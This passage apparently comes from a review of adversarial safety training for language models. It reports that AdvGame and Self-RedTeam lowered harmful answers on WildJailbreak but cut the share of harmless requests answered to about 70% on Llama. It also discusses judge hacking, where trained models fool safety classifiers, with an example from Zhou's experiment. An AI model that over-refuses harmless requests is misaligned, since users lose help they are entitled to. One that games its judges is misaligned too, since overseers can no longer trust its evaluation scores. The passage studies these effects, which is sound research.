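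Safety gains can come with more refusals of harmless requests. With Llama 3.1-8B, the full AdvGame system reduced harmful answers on WildJailbreak from 58.6% to 6.4%, but the share of harmless requests it answered fell from 98.8% to 69.9%. Paulus and colleagues measured a similar fall, to 72.8%, when they ran Self-RedTeam themselves. The share stayed above 94% for both systems with Qwen.

To check for judge hacking, Liu and colleagues trained a defender with one company's classifier and assessed it with another's, and most safety measures still improved. That alone is weak evidence against judge hacking, since the wrong answers in Zhou's experiment also fooled judges not used in training. Liu and colleagues also report gains on datasets that come with their own labels, where the scores don't depend on such a classifier.
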